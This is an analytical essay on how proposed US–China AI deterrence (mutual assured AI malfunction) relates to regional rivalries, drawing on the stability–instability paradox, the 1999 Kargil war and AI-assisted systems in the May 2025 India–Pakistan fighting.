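# Regional rivalries beneath AI deterrence between the United States and China

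## AI deterrence between great powers and the rivalries beneath it

Great-power AI deterrence is the idea that the United States and China would each hold back from a destabilising AI programme or act because the other could respond with serious harm. It borrows from nuclear strategy, in which each side's ability to retaliate makes an attack look suicidal. Most proposals concern only those two countries. India and Pakistan, India and China, Israel and Iran, and the two Koreas have regional rivalries of their own. Restraint between the United States and China could also restrain these rivals, upset the balance between them or not affect them at all. Which outcome is most likely depends first on what the great-power scheme requires and from which states.

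### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. They named their scheme mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

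Superintelligence is AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, restates the argument that a state with sole access to superintelligence could develop new weapons so quickly that it might undo its rivals' nuclear deterrents. No promise of peaceful use would reassure those rivals, so a rival that saw this coming would threaten to wreck the project before it was finished.

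*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the governments of the United States and China as deterring each other. The main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers and build their own successors. A state that detects one responds in escalating steps: covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical strikes, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The earlier steps give the other side a chance to back down.

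Despite its name, MAIM differs from MAD in that a state acts before its rival's project is complete instead of retaliating after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to the American effort to pre-empt Iran's nuclear development. Strategists would usually call that a preventive strike, an attack meant to stop a rival from acquiring a capability it does not yet have. The comparison comes from one of the regional rivalries, and Iran is far weaker than the United States, which is not true of China.

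### Seeing the project, damaging it and avoiding war

MIRI lists seven conditions for this kind of deterrence. In practice, they require a state to be able to see its rival's project, damage it, and do so without starting a war.

MIRI regards visibility as the main weakness of AI deterrence. Training a model to write better software also makes it better at AI research, so a foreign intelligence service may find no separate project to watch. Developers can add abilities after training, and even they cannot reliably forecast what the next model will do. Progress towards automated research also comes in small steps, none of which plainly crosses a line. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages are arguably here already, given how much AI engineering now depends on AI coding agents. Nuclear deterrence, by contrast,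 has a clear red line in a nuclear attack, as Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. MIRI also considers the plan circular, because the threat of sabotage is meant to secure inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most laboratories have very lax security, and that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to notice and act. They also argue that red lines need not be exact. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without fixing the threshold, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. The comparison is limited because a grid failure is obvious, whereas a foreign government might well not notice that a laboratory had handed its research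 over to AI.

MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a project down. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to a copy saved before the attack. It is also hard to destroy hardware thoroughly with malicious code. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's enrichment programme, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects and both continued more slowly, though MIRI admits that the sample is small. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that the threat of a maiming attack gives a state little reason to stop its project, because it would lose much the same thing by giving the project up.

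Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the supply chains for advanced AI hardware are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years, and that the data centres are too large and too hot to put underground easily. They also argue that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. Sabotage tied to the riskiest methods would push a rival towards safer ones, and a rival would have to spend heavily on protection. If it fortified its project and refused to talk, others would at least know its intentions. All this may be true, but it is a weaker claim than deterrence. It also fits poorly with the premise that sole possession of superintelligence brings domination, since a determined government might then accept a delay of some months and carry on.

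Deterrence by denial means threatening to make a rival's project fail. MIRI argues that if denial cannot guarantee failure, the deterring state has to fall back on deterrence by punishment, which means harm to things the rival values outside its AI programme and carries a much higher risk of uncontrolled war. Rehman and colleagues also worry that a state could strike too early, on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race for superintelligence carries these dangers and that a known ladder of responses reduces them. They see the bid for domination as the aggressive act and argue that sabotage can be proportionate self-defence. They concede that, without cooperative measures, escalation between rational states is unavoidable.

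Critics of the race itself share much of that diagnosis. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) counts preventive war among the catastrophic risks, because even the belief that an adversary is about to gain a decisive advantage gives a state a motive to attack first. The dispute is over whether an announced threat of sabotage makes such a war less likely, and there is little experience to settle it. Apart from export controls, MIRI saw no threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress as of April 2025. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, so the race may not have properly begun.

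### What the scheme assumes about everyone else

MAIM is a plan for a few leading states. MIRI treats the United States and China as the parties and sets aside deterrence by third parties. Hendrycks and Khoja write of superpowers and "capable nations". Russia appears as a country with a weak AI programme that might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their models. Allies appear as states that would have reason to fear a loss of control over the technology. Iran appears only in the nuclear comparison.

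Leaving the other states out means assuming several things about them, though neither text states these as assumptions. One is that none of these states has an AI project large enough to be worth sabotaging. Another is that none of them will carry out sabotage for its own reasons, in a quarrel unrelated to superintelligence. The scheme also works most simply if the important data centres are in the territory of the state that owns the project, and if regional wars do not pull Washington and Beijing onto opposite sides while each is trying to judge the other's intentions.

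### Four rivalries

A regional dyad is a pair of hostile states whose main quarrel is with each other rather than with a distant great power. India and Pakistan fit this definition best. Pairs that include China, Iran or North Korea fit it more loosely, because China's chief competitor is the United States, and Iran and North Korea count it among their principal enemies. A regional dyad becomes a nested rivalry when its weapons, alliances or crises are tied to the rivalry between greater powers.

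South Asia shows how deterrence between great powers can affect a regional rivalry without any alliance. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, find that India has over the past decade put more resources into longer-range weapons apparently meant for China, while Pakistan is still a major factor in its planning. Akhtar (2026), in *Stability under Pressure*, writing from a Pakistani perspective, insists that Pakistan's arsenal responds only to India's. But she allows that the global arms race could affect Pakistan indirectly, because China's nuclear developments shape India's. If China builds up its nuclear forces in response to the United States, some of the pressure to build may reach Pakistan through India.

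The warhead figures in the table are Kristensen and Korda's estimates. They are somewhat uncertain because they are based on public information about each state's forces and on how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium it has probably produced. For 2025, the hostilities column is based on the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026), which counted six armed conflicts between states that year, up from three in 2024.

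| Dyad | Warheads, January 2026 | Patrons | Hostilities since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | India about 190; Pakistan about 170 | India has several arms suppliers and no single patron; China supplies Pakistan | Fighting in May 2025, then a ceasefire |
| India–China | India about 190; China about 620 | India as above; China is itself a great power | Not among the armed conflicts of 2025; the border remains in dispute |
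| Israel–Iran | Israel about 90, undeclared; Iran none | The United States backs Israel; Iran has ties with Russia and China but no firm guarantee of defence | Armed conflict in 2025, with the United States also fighting Iran; war again in 2026 |
| North Korea–South Korea | North about 60; South none | China and Russia back the North; the United States protects the South by treaty | Not among the armed conflicts of 2025; an armistice since 1953 and no peace treaty |

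Only the India–Pakistan and India–China rivalries have declared nuclear weapons on both sides. Even there, the weapons do not prevent all fighting. Akhtar argues that in May 2025 Pakistan's deterrent prevented a general war but not limited conventional exchanges, a pattern strategists call the stability–instability paradox.

Israel neither confirms nor denies its nuclear arsenal, and Iran has no warheads, so the two have no mutual nuclear deterrence for AI deterrence to build on. The imbalance in Korea looks similar, since North Korea has perhaps 60 assembled warheads and enough material for at least 90, while South Korea has none. But South Korea relies on American protection, so the United States is already involved in that rivalry. SIPRI also lists North Korea, alongside Russia, as a party to the conflict with Ukraine.

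### What "AI competition" can mean

Writers use "AI competition" for largely unrelated contests, and a state can do well in one without taking part in another.

MAIM concerns the training of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. Training them takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and a state that wants to compete has to find the chips, electricity and engineers. A country that isn't training such models has no project for its rivals to sabotage in the way Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe.

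Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, likens AI to electricity because it works through other things. She lists military uses including intelligence analysis, support for commanders' decisions, drones and other weapons, and cyber operations. Decision-support software sorts intelligence, proposes targets or recommends actions to a human commander. A regional military can have such software without training a frontier model. It can buy the software from a patron or adapt an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's continuing consent.

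Such uses can still involve nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda report that AI already contributes to many of the systems nuclear-armed states use to command their forces. They assume that it mainly does support work such as maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and does not decide on launches. The greater worry for states with small arsenals is counterforce, an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces meant to limit or prevent retaliation. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear that advanced AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers. Lonergan cites Edward Geist's opposing view that AI may make deception easier and so keep retaliatory forces hidden. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a government quicker to fire in a crisis.

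Lonergan distinguishes between deterring the development of AI and deterring its use. She expects serious obstacles to deterring development, because a state cannot easily threaten a response to a capability that nobody can yet describe, and thinks that deterring particular military uses is more conceivable. MAIM is meant to deter development. Its list of "critical capabilities", which includes highly sophisticated cyberattack, is the part that comes closest to covering regional arsenals, but a better targeting system for Indian or Pakistani drones would not cross any of its red lines.

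Control of data centres is a separate contest, because a state may host large computing sites that belong to foreign companies without training a frontier model or giving its army much AI. Lonergan notes that an adversary can hold the facilities, their energy supply and access to advanced chips at risk. Under MAIM, a state would strike them to halt the training of a dangerous model. A regional enemy may have other motives, such as hurting the host's economy or disrupting services that its armed forces use. Data centres were attacked in the Iran war of 2026, which was not about superintelligence.

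## Why nuclear deterrence permits small wars, and whether AI deterrence would

The stability–instability paradox is the claim that when nuclear weapons make all-out war unlikely, smaller wars become safer to start. If AI deterrence works the same way, restraint between the United States and China could make smaller wars more likely, including wars between the states they arm. But scholars still disagree about whether the paradox explains the conflict between India and Pakistan, the case they most often apply it to.

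In 1954 the British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart wrote that the hydrogen bomb made limited war more likely to the extent that it made full-scale war less likely. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder gave the idea its best-known form in 1965, when he reported a common argument that a more stable nuclear balance reduces stability at lower levels of violence. Snyder added that "one could argue precisely the opposite", as Michael Krepon noted in *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). Robert Jervis restated the claim in 1984 without that caveat, writing that a military balance becomes less stable at lower levels of violence to the extent that it is stable at the level of all-out nuclear war.

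A state may well use nuclear weapons to save itself, but a threat to use them over a border post or a distant ally is hard to believe when the enemy can reply in kind. An attacker who doubts the threat can take something small and expect a small response. Snyder wrote in 1961 that, for this reason, Soviet leaders probably saw a range of minor ventures open to them.

S. Paul Kapur's *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005) describes how the United States tried to solve this problem in Europe by making nuclear war more likely. The United States stationed troops there as a trip wire, placed tactical nuclear weapons in the path of an invading army, and planned limited nuclear strikes that it might more plausibly carry out than a full-scale attack.

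### Kapur's objection

Kapur accepts this account of the Cold War but denies that it fits South Asia. He defines strategic stability as a low probability, as judged by the leaders on each side, that conventional fighting will become nuclear. In Europe, NATO expected the Soviet Union to be the one to seize territory, and the Soviet Union was also stronger on the ground, so it could hope to win if nuclear escalation was unlikely.

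In South Asia, Pakistan is the weaker state and wants to change the border that divides Kashmir, while India would accept the present line. In the early 2000s, by Kapur's figures, India had 744 combat aircraft to Pakistan's 374, and about 3,900 main battle tanks to Pakistan's 2,300. Pakistan might do better in the first weeks of a war, because India's peacetime bases are more scattered. After about six weeks, India could field roughly 28 divisions against Pakistan's 21.

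If both governments thought nuclear war very unlikely, India could answer a Pakistani incursion with a full-scale offensive, and Pakistan would have good reason not to start one. Kapur concludes that the danger of nuclear escalation emboldened Pakistan because it made India afraid to respond with full force. The danger also attracts foreign mediators, whom Pakistan wants and India rejects.

In his account, limited attacks are attractive because the attacks themselves are fairly safe, while the full-scale war that might follow is dangerous. He does not claim that more danger always means more fighting, since Pakistan would not risk a border raid that was likely to bring nuclear war at once.

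The disagreement affects what a government should do. Under Jervis's formula, measures that make nuclear war less likely may bring more small wars. Kapur expects such measures to reduce both, because a weaker state relies on the risk of nuclear war to protect it when it attacks. *How Nuclear South Asia is Like Cold War Europe*, whose title contradicts Kapur's subtitle, defends the paradox. It finds strong similarities between the two regions and argues that conventional instability does not cause challenges to the territorial order in the long run.

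### The Kargil war of 1999

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In February 1999 their prime ministers signed the Lahore Declaration, which promised policies to prevent nuclear and conventional conflict. Early that year, Pakistani soldiers and irregular fighters also crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, in the Kargil sector. They took a strip of mountain 8 to 12 kilometres deep along a 150-kilometre front, from which they could threaten India's supply routes.

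More than 1,000 people died in battle in the 1999 Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan, enough to meet the usual social-science definition of a war. It was the first war between the two countries in 28 years. Krepon notes in *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia* that only a year earlier, the political scientist Devin Hagerty had called it an ironclad law that nuclear states do not fight wars with one another.

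The weaker state moved first, as Kapur's theory predicts. His evidence for what Pakistan believed comes largely from interviews. Benazir Bhutto, prime minister when Pakistan stepped up its support for the Kashmir insurgency in 1989, told him that senior officers were sure India could not go to conventional war because Pakistan had a nuclear deterrent. Jalil Jilani, a senior foreign ministry official, said that Pakistan felt more confident after the tests and that there were limits to what India could do at Kargil. He said that a conventional conflict could always "get out of hand", and that this had deterred India.

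These are recollections from 2004, and Bhutto was out of office during the war. The civilian government may not have approved the operation. According to Kashmir Times' *Trump's Boast Rekindles Kargil's Buried Secret*, Pakistan's foreign secretary at the time has said that neither he nor Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif knew about the infiltration when it began, and that the army gave them a full briefing only on 17 May. Haleema Saadia writes in the Stimson Center's *25 Years After Kargil* that Pakistani decision-makers argued during the crisis that they had no usable nuclear weapons. If so, the army was relying more on India's fear of a nuclear response than on an ability to deliver one.

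Pakistan's conduct over time is better evidence that the bomb mattered. For most of the 1990s, when its nuclear capability was an open secret, Pakistan only backed insurgents, but after the tests it sent its own army. This change does not show which theory is right. Kapur himself writes that the operation rested on the assumption that a limited attack would not immediately set off a nuclear war, which is close to what Jervis would say. The two accounts differ on whether that assumption or India's fear of a wider war did more to encourage the attack.

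India's restraint is easier to document. When Pakistan attacked Kashmir in 1965, India widened the war to other parts of the border. In 1999 it ruled that out, although its soldiers had to attack uphill under artillery and machine-gun fire, mostly above 15,000 feet. It increased its force in the sector from fewer than 10 infantry battalions to more than 50, and its navy moved into position to threaten a blockade of Karachi. Kapur, citing an interview with the former Indian army chief V. P. Malik, attributes the decision not to widen the war at least partly to fear of a Pakistani nuclear response. He gave nuclear weapons less credit in a debate with Šumit Ganguly, summarised in New Paradigms Forum's *South Asian Stability & Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. Ganguly argues that nuclear weapons kept the rivalry under control, while Kapur argues that the crises ended for unrelated reasons.

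American pressure also helped to end the war. Officials in Washington feared that both sides would mobilise and slide into a full-scale war that could turn nuclear, according to an American account quoted in Open's *Kargil and Clinton*. The danger drew in the United States, as Pakistan had hoped a great power would be drawn in, but Washington sided against Pakistan. Sharif asked to meet President Bill Clinton, and they met on 4 July. Clinton came with a press statement ready that blamed the crisis entirely on Pakistan, as Outlook India's *Excerpts* recounts. Pakistan withdrew in return for little more than Clinton's promise to take a personal interest in Kashmir.

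India's interpretation of the war fits the original paradox better. "Kargil showed the way," Malik told Kapur, reasoning that if Pakistan could fight a limited war without nuclear escalation, India could do something similar. Indian leaders who now thought the nuclear balance was fairly stable began to threaten limited war. After an attack on the Indian parliament in December 2001, India massed about 500,000 troops along the frontier, but began withdrawing them in October 2002 without attacking.

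Kapur stresses that India was defending the existing border and that violence later declined. But a belief that nuclear war was unlikely had made conventional war easier to contemplate, which is broadly consistent with Jervis's formula. The two theories may therefore describe different states, because confidence that a war will stay conventional emboldens the stronger side, while fear that it will turn nuclear protects the weaker one.

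### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A government is considering a limited attack that would gain it 10 and cost it 4. There is also a small probability, *p*, of a catastrophe that would cost it 1,000. The expected value of attacking is

10 − 4 − 1,000*p* = 6 − 1,000*p*.

The attack is worth the risk only if *p* is below 0.6%. Suppose the government at first puts the risk at 1%. It then acquires AI systems that it expects to make strikes precise and give a clearer picture of the battlefield, so it lowers its estimate to 0.4%. But the same systems shorten the time for checking warnings, and the true risk rises to 2%.

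| Chance of catastrophe | Expected value of attacking |
|---|---|
| 1%, the estimate before AI | −4 |
| 0.4%, the estimate with AI | +2 |
| 2%, the true risk with AI | −14 |

The government now attacks because it expects to gain 2, but on average it will lose 14. If it had known that the risk was 2%, it would have been more cautious than before. AI is dangerous in this example because it lowers the government's estimate of the risk while raising the true risk.

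A government would be slow to discover the mistake from experience. Ten attacks would pass without catastrophe about 82% of the time if the true risk were 2% per attack, and about 96% of the time if it were 0.4%. A government that had come through ten such crises would still have little basis for telling which risk it had been running, and Malik was drawing his lesson mainly from one crisis.

To add Kapur's argument to this invented example, suppose a full-scale conventional response would reduce the attacker's payoff by another 50. With no nuclear danger, the defender responds in full 30% of the time, so the attack has an expected value of 6 − 15 = −9. A 0.2% chance of catastrophe makes the defender more cautious, and it responds in full only 5% of the time, so the attack is worth 6 − 2.5 − 2 = +1.5. At a 1% chance of catastrophe, the defender never responds in full, but the attack is worth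 6 − 10 = −4. The weaker state therefore gains by attacking only when the nuclear danger is large enough to deter a full response but not so large that it outweighs the gains from attacking.

The arithmetic shows why a drop of less than one percentage point in an estimate could matter a great deal, although no cabinet calculates like this and leaders may disagree about what counts as a gain.

### AI in conventional forces

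One way to apply the paradox to AI is to assume that nuclear deterrence stays the same while AI changes conventional forces. India and Pakistan still deter all-out war with nuclear weapons, but AI in their drones, air defences and intelligence systems makes a limited war look more controllable. This can happen even if neither state uses AI in its nuclear command.

Leaders may lower their estimates of the risk for several reasons. Khan (2026), in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, notes that the new systems offer faster responses, better targeting and greater awareness of the battlefield. Drones can make an attack easier to deny. Saadia points out that armed drones and cyberattacks can do serious damage without coming near the nuclear threshold.

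The true risk could rise for some of the same reasons. Khan warns that commanders in a fast exchange may have only seconds to verify a threat. They may also trust a machine's output even when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. A misread radar track or a forged signal could then prompt retaliation before political leaders had time to intervene.

*A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) distinguishes accidental escalation, which a state never intended, from inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts deliberately without knowing that it has crossed its enemy's red line. An air-defence system that fires on the wrong target could cause accidental escalation. Better targeting would not prevent inadvertent escalation, which could follow from an accurate strike on a base that the attacker did not know was important to the enemy's nuclear forces.

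Better surveillance also makes states fear a counterforce strike, meaning one that would disarm them by destroying their nuclear forces. Khan, like Rendall and colleagues, thinks this fear can do harm even if it is unfounded. Horowitz and colleagues caution that such a strike requires tracking targets in real time, which limits how much AI can help.

Khan concludes that the paradox grows stronger as the battlefield becomes more transparent and reaction times shorten. This does not quite follow from the paradox as Jervis stated it, because most of the dangers she describes make nuclear escalation more likely, which by his formula should discourage small wars. Her conclusion holds if leaders fail to notice the added risk, as in the worked example. On Kapur's theory, it could also hold for Pakistan, because the added risk would give Pakistan more cover.

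AI could make crises safer. Horowitz and colleagues expect that well-designed automation could reduce accidents and give decision-makers more time. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, reviews similar proposals, such as more reliable detection of threats, but thinks they require more transparency and trust than nuclear rivals usually have. Her argument is conceptual, and she makes no claim about how far any state has put AI into its nuclear forces.

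A year after the May 2025 fighting, *How South Asian military calculus has changed after May 2025* (2026), in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, reported that India and Pakistan both appear to think they can sustain limited conventional operations and still avoid full-scale war. The article is some evidence that they hold this belief, but weaker evidence about AI, because it attributes the change mainly to precision strikes, drones, long-range weapons and air defences. It mentions AI-assisted targeting only as something India is likely to rely on more.

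To confirm that AI plays a part, researchers would need records or testimony showing that AI-assisted systems made escalation seem easier to control, and that leaders therefore approved an attack they would otherwise have rejected. War games would also support the claim if players with AI tools attacked more often and gave lower estimates of the nuclear risk than players without them in the same crisis. The claim would be weakened if players with AI tools became more cautious, or if limited attacks became just as common between rivals with the same missiles and drones but little AI.

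Which side became bolder would also matter. If AI persuaded India that it could fight without nuclear escalation, Kapur's theory implies that Pakistan would lose some of the protection its nuclear weapons provide and should provoke India less. But Pakistan might not accept that loss. Horowitz and colleagues expect a state that falls behind in conventional automation to rely more heavily on nuclear weapons, which would bring back the risk of nuclear escalation that India thought it had avoided.

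### A standoff over frontier AI

The paradox might also apply to AI deterrence. Lesser AI conflicts would then continue during a standoff between the United States and China. These might include cyberattacks, sabotage of smaller projects, or wars in which each country supplies AI tools to a client.

Krepon describes how the Cold War nuclear standoff pushed competition into activities that seemed safer, including proxy wars, in which each side could hurt the other without fighting it directly. A standoff over frontier AI could have a similar effect on nested rivalries if Washington and Beijing came to see competing through regional clients as relatively safe. It would have much less effect on a regional dyad such as India and Pakistan, because an agreement or standoff between the great powers protects neither country from the other. Their own nuclear weapons would still be the main thing keeping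 a war between them small.

Nuclear deterrence permits small wars as a side effect, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) deliberately relies on low-level conflict, in the form of covert sabotage and cyberattacks, to enforce restraint. Such attacks would therefore not prove that the stability-instability paradox was at work. Evidence for the paradox would be attacks unrelated to stopping a dangerous AI project, made by states that thought the standoff over frontier AI would keep the response small.

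In a convincing test, the United States and China would first hold back from a frontier project for fear of the response. Lesser AI attacks would then increase between them or their clients, and by more than among states outside the standoff. Statements or internal records would link the restraint to the attacks. If attacks increased everywhere at the same rate, the falling cost of drones and AI tools would be a simpler explanation. If both governments avoided even minor sabotage because they saw it as the first step towards war, the paradox would not apply.

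Whether AI deterrence would permit small wars cannot yet be tested, because there is no record of it to examine. Even if an AI standoff develops, its effects will be hard to separate from those of nuclear weapons, which already give the United States and China good reason to avoid a major war.

### Where the analogy fails

The differences between AI and nuclear weapons mainly weaken the idea of a standoff over frontier AI, in which AI or the sabotage of AI has to provide the threat that keeps a war limited. When armies add AI to their conventional forces, nuclear weapons still provide that threat.

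Nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, but there is no agreed threshold for the use of AI, which armies and laboratories are adopting gradually. A government cannot count on a small attack staying below the threshold if its rival draws the line elsewhere. Zatsepina's study of Russia suggests that agreeing on rules would not be enough. Russian doctrine treats deterrence as a continuous activity, in peace and war, that combines military and non-military measures, so governments that use the same terms may still expect different things.

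Washington and Moscow developed tacit rules, but Krepon finds that most of their worst crises came in the first fifteen years of nuclear competition, before those rules were clear. Countries competing in AI might face a similarly dangerous period, and the technology could change several times before that period ended.

Most damage to an AI project can also be repaired, since developers keep saved copies and can rebuild a wrecked data centre. In the worked example, if the worst outcome were a loss of 100 instead of 1,000, the attack would be worthwhile at any risk below 6%, ten times the earlier limit. Fear of the response would then do less to prevent large attacks, and the paradox depends on large attacks being deterred. Proponents of MAIM do fear one loss that might be permanent, a rival's domination through superintelligence. But a state risks that loss by holding back, so the fear gives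 it a reason to attack.

Possession of advanced AI is also harder to verify than possession of nuclear weapons. The 1998 tests showed that India and Pakistan had working weapons, and Kapur thinks this made Pakistan bolder than it had been with an undeclared capability. A state can publish the results of an AI model, but it can also exaggerate them or keep its best model secret, and a thief can copy a model without weakening its owner. Krepon quotes the political scientist Richard Betts as saying that such uncertainty about nuclear weapons can make an enemy more cautious but also leaves more room for miscalculation.

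## India and Pakistan: the May 2025 fighting and the gap in military AI

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025 with cruise missiles, ballistic missiles and drones. *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) calls it the worst direct violence between them since the Kargil war of 1999. India's army later said it had used AI heavily. The fighting is therefore the best available case of two nuclear-armed regional rivals using AI-assisted systems in a war against each other, although most public information about those systems comes from Indian officials.

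### From the Pahalgam attack to India's strikes

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at a tourist meadow near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. A group called the Resistance Front claimed the attack and later withdrew the claim. India blamed Pakistan. According to *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, by the former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood (2026), Pakistan called the attack an Indian false-flag operation and asked for an international investigation.

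*Four Days in May* (2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary for the Stimson Center, is the most detailed early reconstruction of the fighting. He finds that India published little evidence linking Pakistan to the Resistance Front, but that most foreign governments accepted India's conclusion because Pakistan had a long record of supporting militants.

On 23 April India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, under which the two countries share the rivers of the Indus basin. It also closed the main land crossing and cancelled visas. Pakistan closed its airspace to Indian aircraft and said on 24 April that it would treat any diversion of water as an act of war. Neither country launched strikes for the next two weeks, which gave Pakistan time to evacuate places that India seemed likely to hit.

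Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India attacked nine sites that it described as terrorist infrastructure. Five were in Pakistan-administered Kashmir and four in Pakistan's Punjab province. The strikes on Muridke and Bahawalpur went deeper into Punjab than any since the 1971 war, and India fired cruise missiles at Pakistan for the first time. India said it had killed more than 100 terrorists, while Pakistan said 40 civilians had died. Clary doubts the Indian figure because Pakistan had so much warning.

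India avoided attacking Pakistan's air defences that night to show that it was not seeking a wider war. That choice may have led to the loss of several aircraft. Pakistan claims to have shot down six Indian jets, and Indian officials at first would neither confirm nor deny any loss. Clary finds evidence for up to four. The Washington Post identified wreckage of a Rafale and a Mirage 2000, neither of which Pakistan flies, at two of three crash sites in India. NBR's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* lists four losses, adding a MiG-29 and a Sukhoi-30. An analyst quoted by Lokmat Times, an Indian outlet, argues that early reports exaggerated Pakistan's success, citing a Swiss centre for military history. The number of aircraft lost and the weapons that hit them are still disputed.

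### Drones, missiles and a ceasefire

According to India, Pakistan sent drones and missiles against 15 places in northern and western India on the night of 7–8 May. Until the last night of the conflict, Pakistan denied making any such attacks. Videos and debris show that Indian air defences were firing at something. On the morning of 8 May, India used Israeli-made drones against Pakistani air-defence radars, including one at Lahore, and called the attack a proportionate reply. The Pakistani public had heard only its own army's denial, so it saw the Lahore strike as an unprovoked attack on one of the country's largest cities.

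A larger round followed on the night of 8–9 May, when Pakistan attacked 36 places by NBR's count. Indian newspapers reported that many of the drones were cheap and basic, and that Pakistan may have sent them to clutter radar screens and make air-defence crews reveal their positions. India again attacked radars. Each radar it destroyed would have made a later air attack easier, which may be why Pakistan did not see these strikes as restrained.

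The order of events on the night of 9–10 May is the least certain part of the fighting. Shortly after midnight, Indian defences intercepted something near Sirsa, about 130 kilometres from the border, possibly a Pakistani Fatah-II ballistic missile. At about 1:45 a.m., Pakistan's military spokesman claimed that India had fired six missiles that landed in Indian Punjab. Clary finds no evidence for this and suggests that Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for firing its own missiles, or may have misread signs of an Indian attack. At about 2:30 a.m., India struck Nur Khan airbase, beside Rawalpindi, where Pakistan's army has its headquarters, and then at least ten other sites. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, later told Reuters that the attack on Nur Khan had left Pakistan "no option but to retaliate", but India says its own strikes were the retaliation.

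Commercial satellite images confirm damage at most of the Pakistani airbases that India said it had hit. Pakistan claimed major damage at 15 Indian bases, but no public image shows it, and India admitted only limited damage at four. A rumour that India had hit a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills is based on ambiguous video and false reports of a radiation leak, and India's air force denies hitting the site.

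On the morning of 10 May, Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. Three hours later the defence minister said no meeting was scheduled. That afternoon the two armies' heads of operations agreed by telephone to stop firing at 5 p.m. Indian time. Washington says it mediated, while India insists the agreement was purely bilateral. Clary estimates that the fighting killed fewer than 200 people, more than 50 of them near the Line of Control in Kashmir, where the armies shelled each other throughout.

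### What AI did

Akashteer, an air-defence network made by the state-owned company Bharat Electronics, is the system Indian officials praise most. It combines data from many radars into one picture of the sky and sends it to even the smallest air-defence units, so a gun crew can see an aircraft that its own radar has missed. It also sorts friendly aircraft from hostile ones, as an Indian officer explained in The Week's *Akashteer didn't roar or flash it listened calculated struck* (2025). It was first used in combat in May 2025.

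India signed the Akashteer contract in March 2023 for 19.8 billion rupees, according to The Hitavada's *BEL's Akashteer proves its mettle*. The defence magazine DefStrat reports that the army had received just over 100 of a planned 455 units by early 2025. Akashteer therefore covered only part of the force. The air force has its own larger network, which DefStrat describes as the main one in the fighting. It assigned threats to particular weapons and suggested which interceptor to fire.

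India's defences seem to have worked. Clary thinks they largely defeated the drone attacks and probably stopped many of the missiles. It is unknown how much AI contributed. Kumar, Kataria and Rane, writing for the Indian government, claim that Akashteer "decides faster" than any other system in the world, but offer no test results. According to PIB, the government's press bureau, the army's head of operations credited a mix of old and modern weapons along with electronic warfare. Air forces have used computers to merge radar data for decades, and public descriptions of Akashteer do not distinguish machine learning from this older automation.

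In October 2025 Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who had run the Indian army's information systems during the fighting, told reporters that the army had combined 23 applications to give a single picture of operations, intelligence and supplies. Small language models helped collate reports. One program forecast wind and weather over Pakistani territory to help long-range artillery aim better. Another collected the radio and radar emissions of Pakistani units and tracked their movements. Sahni said that humans remained in the loop throughout, according to Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025).

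ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation* quotes Sahni as saying at that briefing that a model built on 26 years of data, together with live information, was 94% accurate in showing where a gun or missile unit would be on the border. Rediff's report on the same briefing gives the figure as "over 90 per cent". Nobody outside the army has verified either figure. Neither report explains how close a prediction had to be to count as correct, how many predictions the army checked, or how it learned the true positions of Pakistani weapons that it did not destroy.

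The public record of AI use is much thinner for Pakistan than for India, although The Jerusalem Post describes AI as central and openly declared on both sides. Pakistan's air force attributed its success on 7 May to its study of the electromagnetic environment and to better awareness of the battlefield, which could involve AI but need not.

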